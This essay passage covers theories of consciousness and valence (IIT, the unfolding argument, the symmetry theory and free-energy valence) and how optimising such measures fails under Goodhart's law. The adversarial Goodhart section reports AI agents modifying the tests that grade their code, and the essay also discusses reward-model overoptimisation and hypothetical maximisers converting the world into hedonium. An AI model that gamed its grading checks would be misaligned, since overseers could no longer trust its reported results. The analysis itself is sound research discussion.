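The international INTREPID project compares IIT with two theories in which the brain constructs experience by predicting its own inputs. In *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (2025), Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, who include supporters of all three theories, review where the theories agree and differ. One of the project's questions is whether inactive neurons contribute to consciousness (Templeton World Charity Foundation, *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness*, 2025).

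Disabling neurons that are already silent would test IIT's mathematics more directly than anything in the 2025 experiment. In IIT, a silent neuron still counts if it is able to fire, so disabling it should change the experience even though activity elsewhere in the brain stays the same. Theories that tie experience to neurons' activity would predict no change. If the effect appeared, it would be much stronger evidence for IIT than PCI is.

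*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to compare the two theories in monkeys and mice. In animals, researchers can record from many single neurons, which the 2025 experiment did not do. But animals cannot describe what they see, so the researchers must infer it from trained behaviour.

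### The unfolding argument

Doerig and colleagues argued in 2019 that no experiment that relies on reports or behaviour could test IIT. This well-known objection is called the unfolding argument.

1. Take a recurrent network of 100 units that gives its answer after 50 time steps.
2. Make 50 copies of it in a row. Connect each unit to its targets in the next copy instead of its own, and feed the outside input to every copy.
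3. Signals now pass from one copy to the next and never return, so the new network is feed-forward. After 50 steps, the last copy gives the same answer as the original.
4. Under IIT, the original may have a large Φ. The unfolded network has a φs of zero, and so does every part of it, because no unit can affect itself even indirectly.
5. The two networks behave identically, so behaviour cannot show whether IIT is right to call one conscious and the other not.

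The unfolded network is much larger, with 5,000 units here, and works only for a fixed number of steps. The step limit hardly matters for the argument, since every experiment ends. Doerig and colleagues relied on a general theorem that feed-forward networks can match the behaviour of recurrent ones to any desired accuracy.

Suppose someone looking at a face says "I see a face", and IIT correctly predicts that experience from the person's brain. A scientist then swaps the brain for its unfolded twin, which also says "I see a face", but IIT now predicts no experience. If the scientist trusts the twin's report, IIT is wrong. If not, the scientist needs some other reason for having trusted the same words from the original.

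Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel generalised the argument beyond feed-forward networks. Hoel (2026), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, explains that testing any theory of consciousness means comparing the theory's prediction, which comes from a system's inner workings, with the scientist's inference about what the system experiences, which comes from its reports and behaviour. If the two are independent, someone can always replace the inner workings with something else that behaves the same, such as a table listing the right output for every input. The prediction then changes but the inference does not, so the two disagree.

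A theory that bases its predictions on a system's internal workings risks refutation by substitution. A theory can avoid this risk by basing its predictions on behaviour alone, but then they can never disagree with the scientist's inferences, so scientists learn nothing new from it. For example, no experiment could disprove the claim that being conscious is just acting conscious, and Hoel calls such theories trivial.

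Hoel now argues that theories about software face the same choice. Any behaviour that a computer can produce has a shortest program that produces it. If a theory treats this program differently from the one actually running, it is open to the substitution argument, and if it treats all programs with the same behaviour alike, it is a theory of behaviour. If this is correct, the argument counts against global workspace theory as much as against IIT. To avoid the problem, Hoel proposes tying consciousness to continual learning, because a fixed network cannot substitute for one that keeps changing as it learns.

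IIT's supporters can reply that how much a report counts as evidence depends on what produces it. They start from each person's own experience, which Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch describe as "the one fact I am absolutely certain of". Other people have similar brains, so their reports are good evidence that they have similar experiences. Scientists can test the theory on people and then use it to judge systems whose reports are not good evidence. A recording of the words "I am in pain" is not in pain, and few people would reject a theory for implying this. Hoel's argument relies on a similar judgement, since he holds that no worthwhile theory could classify a lookup table as conscious.

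I think this reply defeats the claim that IIT is already refuted.

Accepting the reply means that tests on people cannot distinguish IIT from a theory that makes the same predictions about brains but different ones about everything else.

### Why IIT denies that computers are conscious

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) examines Tononi and Koch's claim that an ordinary digital computer has very little Φ whatever program it runs. Each transistor's next state depends on only a tiny part of the machine, so Tononi and Koch expect a computer to break up into many small complexes. A program changes what the transistors do but not how they are wired. If IIT is right, even a perfect neuron-by-neuron simulation of someone's brain would therefore experience nothing.

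In 2024, Findlay and colleagues analyzed the 117-unit computer mentioned earlier, which perfectly simulates a network whose Φ is more than 60 times its own. Φ depends on a system's wiring rather than its material, so a silicon chip whose circuits had the right kind of feedback could score as high as a brain.

Functionalists disagree. They hold that consciousness depends on how a system's states relate to its inputs, its outputs and each other, so anything organised like a brain in these respects would be conscious too. The philosopher David Chalmers supported this view by imagining that surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with electronic equivalents, without ever changing the person's behaviour. If consciousness disappears, it must either vanish suddenly when one particular neuron is replaced or fade while the person continues to insist that nothing is different.

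Shanahan adapts the story to IIT by supposing that tiny devices pass each neuron's signals to an outside computer, which gradually takes over the whole brain. The subject is Tononi, who does not know about the procedure. His digital twin still defends IIT and insists that he is conscious. When the twin sees a scan of his own head, he has to doubt the scan, deny his consciousness or give up his view of computers. Shanahan expects him to give up his view.

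Shanahan then offers the real Tononi $10,000 to become the twin for a while, undergo torture, and return to his biological brain with no memory of it. If IIT is right, nobody would suffer, and Tononi would lose nothing by accepting. Shanahan doubts that anyone would accept. But refusing would not show that the theory is false, or even that Tononi disbelieves it, because someone 95% sure of IIT would still have good reason not to take a 5% chance of feeling the torture for $10,000.

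A more serious problem is how people know they are conscious. Tononi says he is certain of it, but not because he has measured his Φ. The twin says the same thing for corresponding reasons, with almost no Φ. So it seems Tononi would have made the claim even if his Φ were low. Tononi could answer that his certainty comes from having the experience, not from making the claim. That may satisfy him, but other people have only the claim to go on.

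In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Anil Seth, Ned Block and Tononi concluded that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. The neuroscientist Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, objects that they define intelligence as performing functions of any kind. Under that definition, any ability researchers could measure in an AI counts as intelligence and not as evidence of consciousness, so their argument settles the question before any experiment.

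*From cacophony to hierarchy* traces the disagreement to differing views about which level of description matters, such as behaviour, computation or physical causal structure. In its model, the probability that current language models are conscious ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions. These figures illustrate how much the assumptions matter and are not estimates from data.

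### The dispute over pseudoscience

The adversarial test also set off an argument about whether IIT is science. After its first results became public in 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. In 2025 a group of critics writing as "IIT-Concerned" repeated the charge, and Tononi and colleagues replied.

The critics complain mainly that experiments have tested only proposals about where and when conscious activity occurs in the brain, not the theory's central claim that an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure. They object to presenting the theory as well supported when it has such striking implications, including that an inactive grid of logic gates could be conscious.

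Tononi and his colleagues reply that IIT starts from the properties of experience and leads to predictions that experiments can contradict. In their view, the critics assume, also without proof, that consciousness is a kind of computation, and so explain what conscious beings do instead of what they feel.

Each side is right about a different part of the theory. The proposals about the brain are ordinary science, and the missing synchrony shows that they can fail. The critics have a good case that the identity claim is untestable, although the planned work on inactive neurons may allow part of it to be tested. But the unfolding argument applies to many rival theories too, so if an untestable core makes IIT pseudoscience, those theories are pseudoscience as well. *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) describes an October 2026 paper in which the neuroscientists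 Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen conclude that the field's grand theories have not proved useful.

### A correlation in brains or an identity everywhere

Barrett and colleagues distinguish weak from strong IIT. Weak IIT is the claim that certain measures of information and integration correlate with consciousness in particular experimental settings. Strong IIT is the claim that every experience, in any physical system, is identical to what the theory's calculation describes. The PCI results support weak IIT without requiring the strong version.

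Weak IIT applies only to brains like those that researchers have tested. When people fall asleep or go under anaesthesia, much changes in their brains besides integration, and experiments on people may not reveal which of these changes matter for experience. Similarly, a hot exhaust pipe is a good sign that a petrol car has been running, but this test doesn't work for electric cars because they have no exhaust pipe.

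It would be easy to build a device with a misleadingly high PCI. In one such device, a pulse would travel down a one-way chain of units, each of which triggers a different, random-looking set of electrodes. The response would be the same every time and hard to compress, so the device would probably score above 0.31. Yet the chain has no loops, so its φs is zero. So although PCI separates sleeping people from waking ones almost perfectly, a system can score high on it and still have no integrated information according to the theory that inspired it.

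An AI maximising Φ would reliably increase experience only if strong IIT is true and Φ correctly measures how much experience a system has, as well as whether it has any. The evidence from humans covers a narrow range of systems and mostly distinguishes only between conscious and unconscious. None of it helps determine whether a ring of 40 gates has more experience than a ring of 20, let alone more than a person.

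## Formulas for how good or bad an experience feels

Φ is the sum of the values of a system's distinctions and relations. None of these values can be negative, so the lowest possible Φ is zero. Φ does not measure whether an experience is good or bad, so someone in agony could have the same Φ as someone in ecstasy.

Swapping the labels "on" and "off" on every unit of a system changes only the names, so Φ stays the same. The mutual pair from earlier has a Φ of 4 ibits both when its units are both on and when they are both off. If "on" corresponded to pleasure and "off" to pain, Φ would not distinguish the two states.

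In IIT, Φ measures only the quantity of an experience, while its character depends on its whole cause-effect structure. IIT could therefore be correct as a theory of consciousness even though Φ doesn't distinguish joy from agony. If it is, the difference between them is somewhere in that structure, and a second formula would be needed to extract it.

An AI with such a formula could multiply each subject's Φ by its valence, on a scale from −1 to +1, and maximise the total. But Φ grows so fast with size that the largest subject would dominate the total. By the estimates given earlier, a ring of 40 gates has more than 10<sup>238</sup> ibits, while two rings of 20 have fewer than 10<sup>106</sup> between them. A very slightly unpleasant experience in the large ring, at −0.01, would outweigh perfect bliss in both small ones by a factor of at least 10<sup>130</sup>. An error in the sign of the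 largest subject's valence would therefore matter more than the accuracy of all the other values.

### The symmetry theory of valence

In *Principia Qualia*, the philosopher Michael Johnson (2016) tries to read valence from an IIT-style structure. Johnson later co-founded the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a non-profit that studies consciousness. He assumes that every experience has a corresponding mathematical object with the same structure as the experience, and that this structure is rich and probably includes a geometry. He also assumes that valence is a real, definite property of experiences, so some feature of the object must correspond to it.

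To narrow down what the feature could be, Johnson looks for a mathematical property similar to pleasantness, which seems to be simple, have no parts, matter a great deal and belong to an experience as a whole. He also looks for pleasures that evolution does not easily explain, since these may reveal what pleasure is. His main example is music, which remains powerful without lyrics or company. Adding dissonance can abruptly make it unpleasant, and hearing two favourite songs at once is worse than hearing one.

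He concludes that the pleasantness of being a system is the symmetry of the object that describes its experience. A symmetry is a change that leaves something as it was. A square has eight: four rotations (counting no rotation at all) and four reflections. QRI's *Symmetry Theory of Valence* presents the hypothesis as a law of nature that applies to every conscious system.

Johnson does not claim to have deduced that pleasure is symmetry in an experience. Other properties, including size, are also simple and belong to the whole object, and Φ would pass much of the test. The musical examples are weaker evidence than they look because they concern symmetry in sounds, while the theory concerns symmetry in experiences. A reader of Johnson's text suggested that symmetry may often trigger pleasure without being the same thing as pleasure.

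The assumption that valence is a single quantity may also be wrong. Someone watching a sad film may enjoy it and feel miserable at the same time. Anyone who scored the whole experience with a single number would have to average these feelings or treat one as an illusion.

### Which object, and which symmetry?

To apply the theory to a brain, scientists would need three things, which QRI sets out formally:

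- a space **S** containing every possible experience;
- a function that turns recordings of a brain into a point in **S**;
- a method for reading properties such as valence from that point.

Anyone applying the symmetry theory would also have to know which physical processes matter for experience and where one subject ends and another begins. IIT offers answers to both questions, but the symmetry theory does not depend on those answers and has none of its own.

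The choice of **S** affects the result. Suppose a very simple experience has three qualities, and a scientist records their intensities as 2, 2 and 2. All six ways of reordering the numbers leave the record unchanged, so it has six symmetries. If the scientist measures the third quality in units half the size, the record becomes 2, 2 and 4. It contains the same information but has only two symmetries.

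Two objects with the same structure always have the same symmetries, so the second record must have lost some structure, namely the fact that the three intensities were equal. Someone therefore has to know which facts about an experience the object must preserve. QRI suggests that choosing the object may become trivial once physicists have identified the right physical substrate, because the object could then be the physical description itself. Until then, QRI would favour the object that needs the least processing of the data. It also doubts that plausible objects would differ greatly in symmetry.

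The proposed measure of symmetry makes this last claim hard to accept. In a 2023 restatement of the theory, which QRI's *PrincipiaQualia* quotes, Johnson called the number of an object's symmetries the gold standard. He acknowledged that calculating it for a mind may be impossible for the foreseeable future, and that "it only takes one point out of position to break a symmetry". Mayeux's ring of 11 gates has 11 symmetries when every gate is on, one for each way of turning it. Switching off one gate leaves only the trivial symmetry of doing nothing. Noise in any measurement of a brain would probably destroy its exact symmetries in the same way, so researchers would have to use an approximate measure.

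The theory also gives no basis for choosing whether pleasantness is the number of symmetries or its logarithm, and the choice greatly changes how pleasures compare. An object made of 10 interchangeable parts has 10 × 9 × … × 1, or about 3.6 million, symmetries, and one made of 20 has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. One object of 20 parts therefore has over 300 billion times the pleasantness of two objects of 10 parts combined if pleasantness is the number of symmetries, but only about 1.4 times if it is the logarithm.

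### The sign goes missing again

Every object has at least one symmetry, so a count of symmetries, like Φ, can't be negative. In the book, pleasant experiences correspond to symmetry, neutral ones to asymmetry and unpleasant ones to antisymmetry. QRI's examples are a major chord, white noise and nails on a chalkboard, respectively. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1 is symmetrical because it reads the same backwards, while 1, 2, 3, −3, −2, −1 is antisymmetrical because reversing it flips every sign. A full formula would therefore need a measure of antisymmetry and a rule for combining it with the count of symmetries.

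The gap undermines Johnson's first proposed test. Symmetrical things are easy to compress, so he predicted that, at the same degree of consciousness, more pleasant brain states would be more compressible. But both sequences compress equally well, to three numbers and a rule. QRI also holds that extreme experiences, whether very good or very bad, contain little information, and counts this as evidence for the theory. The pain of a stubbed toe, for example, can make an experience simple by driving everything else from someone's mind. A program that used compressibility to find pleasure would probably pick out agony as well.

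Compressibility also conflicts with the perturbational complexity index, which is high when the brain's response to a pulse is hard to compress. An AI that used these two proxies to make people both fully conscious and happy would have to raise complexity by one measure and lower it by the other.

The evidence from meditation is mixed. Supporters of the theory point to electrical recordings from people in jhana, a blissful state of deep concentration, which show smooth, repeating patterns. But *Meditation and complexity*, a review of brain-signal studies, found that signals during meditation in general tended to be more complex than during rest or mind-wandering. This difference was consistent among experienced meditators, although the complexity of signals outside meditation fell with practice. The review gives little reason to expect that pleasant states in general are easier to compress.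 It does not refute Johnson's prediction, however, because the studies compared meditation with rest, not pleasant states with unpleasant ones, and meditators may also have been more alert.

### Looking for consonance in the brain

Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, another of the institute's co-founders, proposed a more specific measure in 2017. It builds on the neuroscientist Selen Atasoy's method of describing brain activity as a sum of waves that resonate on the brain's network of connections, much as a chord is a sum of notes. Gómez-Emilsson would rate every pair of waves in a recording for consonance, dissonance and noise according to their strength, then add up the ratings, and under his proposal more consonance should mean a better experience.

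People consistently rate consonant musical intervals as pleasant and dissonant ones as unpleasant, but researchers still disagree about why. *On the Relevance of Natural Stimuli for the Study of Brainstem Correlates* describes two old explanations. Hermann von Helmholtz thought dissonance is unpleasant because some of the frequencies are too close for the inner ear to separate. For example, notes of 200 and 212 hertz played together pulse 12 times a second and sound rough. Carl Stumpf thought consonance depends on frequencies fitting together. The frequencies of 200 and 300 hertz notes and their overtones are all multiples of 100 hertz, so the ear tends to hear the notes as one sound.

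The difference matters for the brain measure because Helmholtz attributed the unpleasantness of dissonance to a limit of the ear, and brain waves do not pass through the ear. Stumpf's explanation fits the symmetry theory better, because a combination of frequencies with a common base repeats regularly. Someone would still have to show that the same rule applies to brain waves, whose pleasantness nobody has rated in isolation.

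Johnson suggested a direct experiment in which a magnetic coil would stimulate the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, first with whole-number frequencies such as 1, 2, 4 and 6 hertz, and then with slightly mistuned ones such as 1.01, 2.01, 3.98 and 6.02. He predicted that the whole-number set would feel much better. Its combined pattern repeats every second, while the mistuned set takes 100 seconds to repeat. The stimulation would have to last a while. The two sets would be nearly identical at first, since no frequency in his list drifts by more than 7% of a cycle in the first second. He could not afford the experiment, which he thought might need custom hardware.

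His cheaper alternative was to stimulate the vagus nerve through the ear while people listen to music. Stimulation in time with the music should feel better than stimulation timed to different music, and dissonant stimulation should feel worst. The useful comparisons keep the music the same. Dissonant noise with dissonant stimulation would feel bad on any theory, because the noise alone is unpleasant.

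Gómez-Emilsson's measure would be easier to test. Researchers could scan people while they feel peaceful and while they suffer, and check whether consonance is lower during suffering. When a neuroscientist asked the institute for this kind of evidence in 2021, Johnson replied that it was analysing recordings of people in jhana and people who had taken MDMA. He called the first results fairly promising but said the institute had not published any peer-reviewed work on them. He added that scalp electrodes do not locate brain activity accurately enough for the method. That is a reasonable excuse for the delay, but the theory's central prediction remains unconfirmed.

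### Can a rock be happy?

It seems absurd to call a uniform rock happy because it is highly symmetrical. QRI reasonably replies that its theory concerns the symmetry of experiences, so it doesn't apply to things that have none. But an AI using the formula would then need a separate theory of which systems are conscious. If it used IIT, an inactive grid of logic gates would count as conscious, and the grid's very regular structure suggests that the symmetry theory would also count it as happy. Combining the two theories would therefore give the AI more reason to build such grids.

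The theory may also skip too many levels between physical patterns and feelings. A feeling of relief depends on what a person believes about their situation, and brains represent beliefs in patterns whose meaning depends on the rest of the brain. It is unclear why the symmetry of the physical pattern should match how good the person believes their situation is. Johnson has answered that symmetry often appears at many scales at once, so he hopes a physical theory can explain feelings too. His proposed tests assume this, because they measure symmetry in whatever part of the brain is convenient. The brain's left and right halves are roughly mirror images whether a person is happy or miserable, so at least one kind of symmetry at one scale does not correspond to valence.

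Qualia Computing's *On Dark Rooms, Jhanas, Ecstasy, and the Symmetry Theory of Valence* (2021) recounts that the blogger Scott Alexander asked Gómez-Emilsson how literally to take the theory, and had possible counterexamples in mind. The "dark room" is an old problem for theories in which brains try to avoid surprise. If pleasure were simplicity or predictability, people should want to stay in a dark, silent room, the least surprising place, but they usually don't.

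### Valence as falling prediction error

A second family of formulas avoids the dark room by counting only changes in predictability. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, start from Karl Friston's proposal that living things act and learn in ways that reduce a quantity called free energy:

F = D − log₂ p(o)

Here o is what the agent observes, p(o) is the probability its model of the world assigns to o, and −log₂ p(o) is the agent's surprise. D is how far the agent's beliefs are from the best ones its model allows, and it is never negative. Free energy is low when the agent's beliefs are close to the best ones and it observes what it expected.

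Joffily and Coricelli define valence as the speed at which free energy falls. In a world of separate time steps this becomes

valence at time t = −(F<sub>t</sub> − F<sub>t−1</sub>)

so an experience is good if things are becoming more predictable and bad if they are becoming less so. Hope, fear and other emotions depend on whether the change is speeding up or slowing down. The table applies these definitions to an agent whose free energy starts at 8 bits, falls to 3 and goes back up.

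| Step | Free energy | Valence | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | – | – |
| 1 | 7 | +1 | – |
| 2 | 4 | +3 | hope (falling faster) |
| 3 | 3 | +1 | happiness (falling more slowly) |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | disappointment (starting to rise) |
| 5 | 7 | −3 | fear (rising faster) |
| 6 | 8 | −1 | unhappiness (rising more slowly) |

Unlike Φ and a count of symmetries, this formula can give a positive or negative value. An AI could also calculate that value, at least for an agent whose model of the world the AI knows.

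In this formula, valence also controls how fast the agent learns. When things go worse than expected, the agent's model may be out of date, so the agent should give more weight to new evidence. Joffily and Coricelli tested this on a simulated player of a slot machine. The machine paid out half the time for 100 rounds, switched between 90% and 10% every 20 rounds for the next 120, and then returned to half the time for the last 100. A simple learner without valence settled on an estimate of 50% and missed the changes. A learner with valence followed them closely, and it needed fewer variables than a program that explicitly estimated how changeable the machine was. It tracked the changes best with a slightly negative "mood", a constant in the model that makes the learner less confident.

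The simulation shows that the signal is useful for learning, but not that anything with this signal feels good or bad. The slot-machine program presumably had no feelings.

In *Deeply Felt Affect*, Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021) build a related model around action. Their agent estimates how well its model guides its actions, and "affective charge" is the update to that estimate. The charge is positive when the agent becomes more confident in its plans and negative when it becomes less confident. This addresses a weakness of plain prediction error, which is the same size whether an outcome is better or worse than expected. They simulated an agent that learned a T-shaped maze and then had to relearn it when the context reversed. They did not fit the model to people's behaviour and brain activity, which they left for later work.

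Steady pain is a problem for any formula based on change. If someone has the same severe headache for an hour, free energy may be high but constant, and Joffily and Coricelli call the valence of such a state neutral. They cite the view that emotions respond more to changes than to levels, which fits how people adapt to good and bad fortune but not a headache that keeps hurting. The mood constant might represent lasting pain, but the modeller sets it by hand, so the formula does not explain the pain.

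*Metacognitive Feelings* treats these formulas as compatible with theories that trace emotion to how the brain regulates the heart, stomach and other organs. The bodily theories would supply the mechanism, and the formulas would supply the valence. But Jiang and Luo (2025) argue in *Valence Computation as Higher-order Inference via Conceptual Self-Processing* that prediction error alone cannot explain why emotions feel like evaluations. They propose that valence comes from value judgements involving a person's concept of themselves. Applying a formula based on this proposal would require identifying a self-concept in a physical system, which is much harder than measuring surprise.

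Gómez-Emilsson has suggested a way to tell the two families apart. The symmetry theory predicts that a person would feel good if researchers blocked the brain's usual pleasure regions and induced harmonious activity by other means. Prediction-error theories give no reason to expect this unless the induced activity also improved the person's predictions.

### Johnson's case for an exact formula

Before writing the book, Johnson (2015) listed ten ways in which research on valence could help make advanced AI safe. The most ambitious is that an exact definition of pleasure could make it easier to decide what an AI should maximise and to give the AI that goal. The usual alternative is for an AI to learn what people value by watching them. According to QRI's summary, Johnson later objected that human values are vague and inconsistent, and that a learning system may draw the wrong lesson from its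 examples. A formula would avoid both problems.

Johnson's case depends on his stated condition that pleasure is an important core part of what people value or should value. The formula fully defines what to maximise only if pleasure is the only part. Otherwise, someone still has to decide how much pleasure would justify a given loss of freedom, knowledge or friendship, using the same vague and inconsistent values that the formula was supposed to replace.

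Several of his other reasons for wanting a formula require it only to recognise severe suffering, not to rank every possible pleasure. Early AI systems and simulated brains might malfunction in ways that make them suffer, and engineers could use a reliable measure to detect this and stop them. An AI might also create detailed simulations of people to work out what they want, and a definition of suffering would help its designers forbid simulations that suffer. An AI could also use valence to check its plans. However, the symmetry theory is least specific about severe suffering.

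Johnson also warned that people could use the research for mass emotional manipulation or to support totalitarian rule. An AI could use a formula that scores good experiences as positive and bad ones as negative to produce the worst experiences as well as the best, and a single misplaced minus sign in its objective would make an AI meant to produce the best experiences aim for the worst.

### Hedonium

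An AI that maximised pleasure would try to produce as much of it as possible per unit of resource, such as energy or mass. Matter arranged to do this is called hedonium. As with Φ, people are unlikely to be the best arrangement, since much of the human body does not contribute to pleasure.

If the AI used the symmetry theory, it would make everything interchangeable. For example, if 11 gates each compute the XOR of all 11 and every gate is on, any reshuffling of the gates leaves the network unchanged. It therefore has about 40 million symmetries, compared with 11 for Mayeux's ring of the same size. But by IIT's measure, this network is barely unified. Because 1,024 different past states lead to the present one, the present state gives very little information about the past. Under the 2023 rules, that limits the network's φs to about 0.01 ibits, while the ring's is at least 1.

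Gómez-Emilsson studies "cessations", in which experienced meditators report that consciousness briefly stops. Closer to Truth's *QRI’s State-Space, Qualia Formalism, Valence Realism* reports that he treats these as perhaps the simplest possible states of consciousness and expects valence to be closely tied to information content near them. If the simplest experiences are the most symmetrical and symmetry is pleasure, the AI would fill the world with almost empty minds. It would need a second measure to keep it from eliminating experience altogether.

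The prediction-error formula leads somewhere stranger. When the valences of successive steps are added together, all the intermediate values cancel:

total valence = F at the start − F at the end

The agent in the table starts and ends at 8 bits, so its total is zero, whatever happens in between. When observations come from a fixed list of possibilities, surprise cannot fall below zero, and neither can free energy. An agent that starts at 8 bits can therefore never have a lifetime total above 8. The AI would do better to mass-produce new minds that begin in utter confusion, let each one learn to predict a very simple world, and replace it before anything could surprise it again.

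The AI could keep a mind's free energy falling for longer by using a signal that varies continuously, such as a tone that wavers in pitch. Each time the AI halved the wavering, the average surprise of an agent that kept up would fall by 1 bit. Free energy would have no lower limit, so this could continue for as long as the AI could make the tone steadier. The agent's whole life would consist of hearing a tone become slightly more regular. In the model of Hesp and colleagues, the equivalent would be an agent that keeps gaining confidence in its plans, which the AI could most easily produce by giving it a world where nothing difficult ever happens.

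Classical utilitarians who think that well-being is pleasure have reason to welcome hedonium if the formula is right. They want the greatest total pleasure, and it would be odd for them to insist that the pleasure be human. Someone could also value hedonium without wanting it to replace everything else. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could use all of the Sun's output would give up very little by leaving the planet alone, although a strict maximiser would still use the Earth's share.

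Others would regard a universe of hedonium as a catastrophe. Many people value variety, discovery and love for their own sakes, and the minds described above would have none of these. Nebel holds that concern for existing beings gives us reason to preserve them, which counts against replacing people even with something happier. People who care mainly about preventing suffering would see little benefit in creating hedonium. Johnson himself has moved away from the idea that ethics is about maximising pleasure and now favours virtue ethics, which is about good character.

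## What happens when a measure of consciousness is optimised

People might regret a world full of hedonium even if the AI's formula for pleasure were correct. If the formula were wrong, the AI could fill the world with things that score well but feel nothing. That would be a case of Goodhart's law, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

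### Four ways a measure can fail

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary noise. Suppose a hospital has one place on a rehabilitation programme and gives it to the unresponsive patient with the highest perturbational complexity index (PCI), a score based on the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. Some recordings come out high by luck, and the highest score is more likely than the others to be one of them. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that every inexact measure has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it also seems the easiest form to deal with, because anyone who knows how noisy the scores are can lower them to compensate.

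In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to cases unlike those researchers used to check the measure. PCI works in human brains, but it would probably give a misleading result for the one-way chain of units described earlier. Sometimes the measure was only a rough fit to begin with, and errors that were small in ordinary cases become large in extreme ones. Sometimes the relationship between the measure and its target changes, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can record and the reading is too low. This form is harder to anticipate than noise because the change can be sudden.

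Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the score without advancing the goal. Waking an anaesthetised patient would raise their PCI and restore their experience. Implanting electrodes that respond to every pulse with a complicated pattern would also raise PCI, but the patient would remain unconscious. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If long answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long, a program that learns to score answers may reward length itself. Optimising its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

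Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. If a law protected any computer with a φs above some threshold, a company could add a small ring of XOR gates to each machine to get the protection. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged that language models were too weak to manipulate their own scores, but that this could change. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites recent reports of AI agents modifying the tests that grade their code.

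### How much of a high score is real

A simple model shows how much depends on the kind of error. Suppose an AI compares many systems. Each has a true value, say its amount of experience relative to the average, and the AI sees only a score:

score = true value + error

The true values follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors have the same mean and standard deviation and are independent of the true values. They are normal in one version of the model and heavy-tailed in the other, which means that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. For the heavy-tailed errors, the table uses a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to standard deviation 1.

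| Score | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With normal errors, the true value of a high-scoring system is, on average, half its score, because a high score is as likely to come from the error as from the true value. The AI therefore still gets a better system, on average, by choosing a higher score. With heavy-tailed errors, the average true value of a system with a large score s is about 4/s, so almost all of an extreme score is error. An error of 100 turns up about once in five million systems, while a true value of even 10 turns up about once in 10<sup>23</sup>, so a score of 100 is almost certainly due to a large error.

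The correlation between score and true value is 0.71 in both versions, so an engineer cannot use it to work out which kind of error a measure has. At a score of 2, the heavy-tailed measure even looks better, because most of its errors are small. An engineer who tested both measures on ordinary systems might well choose the heavy-tailed one, even though it fails when optimised.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose the errors are independent of the true values, and the AI accepts only systems that score above a threshold, which it keeps raising. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values have a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value of the accepted systems returns to the average for all systems. If the errors instead have sufficiently light tails and the true values have no upper limit, the average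 true value of the accepted systems grows without limit.

Kwa and colleagues also examined the common safeguard of penalising a language model for moving away from its original behaviour during training. When scores are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small penalty by producing an extreme-scoring output very rarely. They then tested two programs that score language models' answers. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous.

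*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) considers a true value between 0 and 1 and a measure of it whose errors follow a power law. Even when the errors' standard deviation was 1/256 of the true value's, stronger selection on the measure first raised the average true value and then brought it back down to ½, the average with no selection. The paper also derives a rule of thumb for how selective it is safe to be. If a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, it is safe to select the top 49%, but no more narrowly than that. Selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. By the same rule, an AI choosing the best of a billion designs would need a correlation within about 5 × 10<sup>−19</sup> of perfect.

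Later work has found cases in which optimising an imperfect measure still helps. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a measure that is always too high by the same amount still ranks everything correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Depending on the errors, optimisation may make the true value rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results in which optimisation stays useful as long as the true value has a heavier tail than the error. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about choosing the highest-scoring of many answers from a language model. Even when scores are heavy-tailed, more samples can keep helping if most of the extreme scores belong to correct answers. The method in *Best-of-Tails* (2026)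 picks the top answer when scores are light-tailed and selects more cautiously when they are not.

### Errors that depend on the system

A measure of consciousness would probably make different errors on different kinds of system, so the assumption of independence is doubtful. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero, yet optimisation still fails. The measure is exact for systems with a true value above 1 or below −1, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 for the mediocre systems in between. A score of 6 almost always belongs to a mediocre system with a large positive error, because true values of 6 are much rarer. However high the AI sets its threshold, the systems that pass have an average true value of about 1 or less. A formula that was accurate for brains and erratic for logic gates could fail in the same way.

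Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out what dependence does when both quantities are normal. The share of a high score that is real is

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

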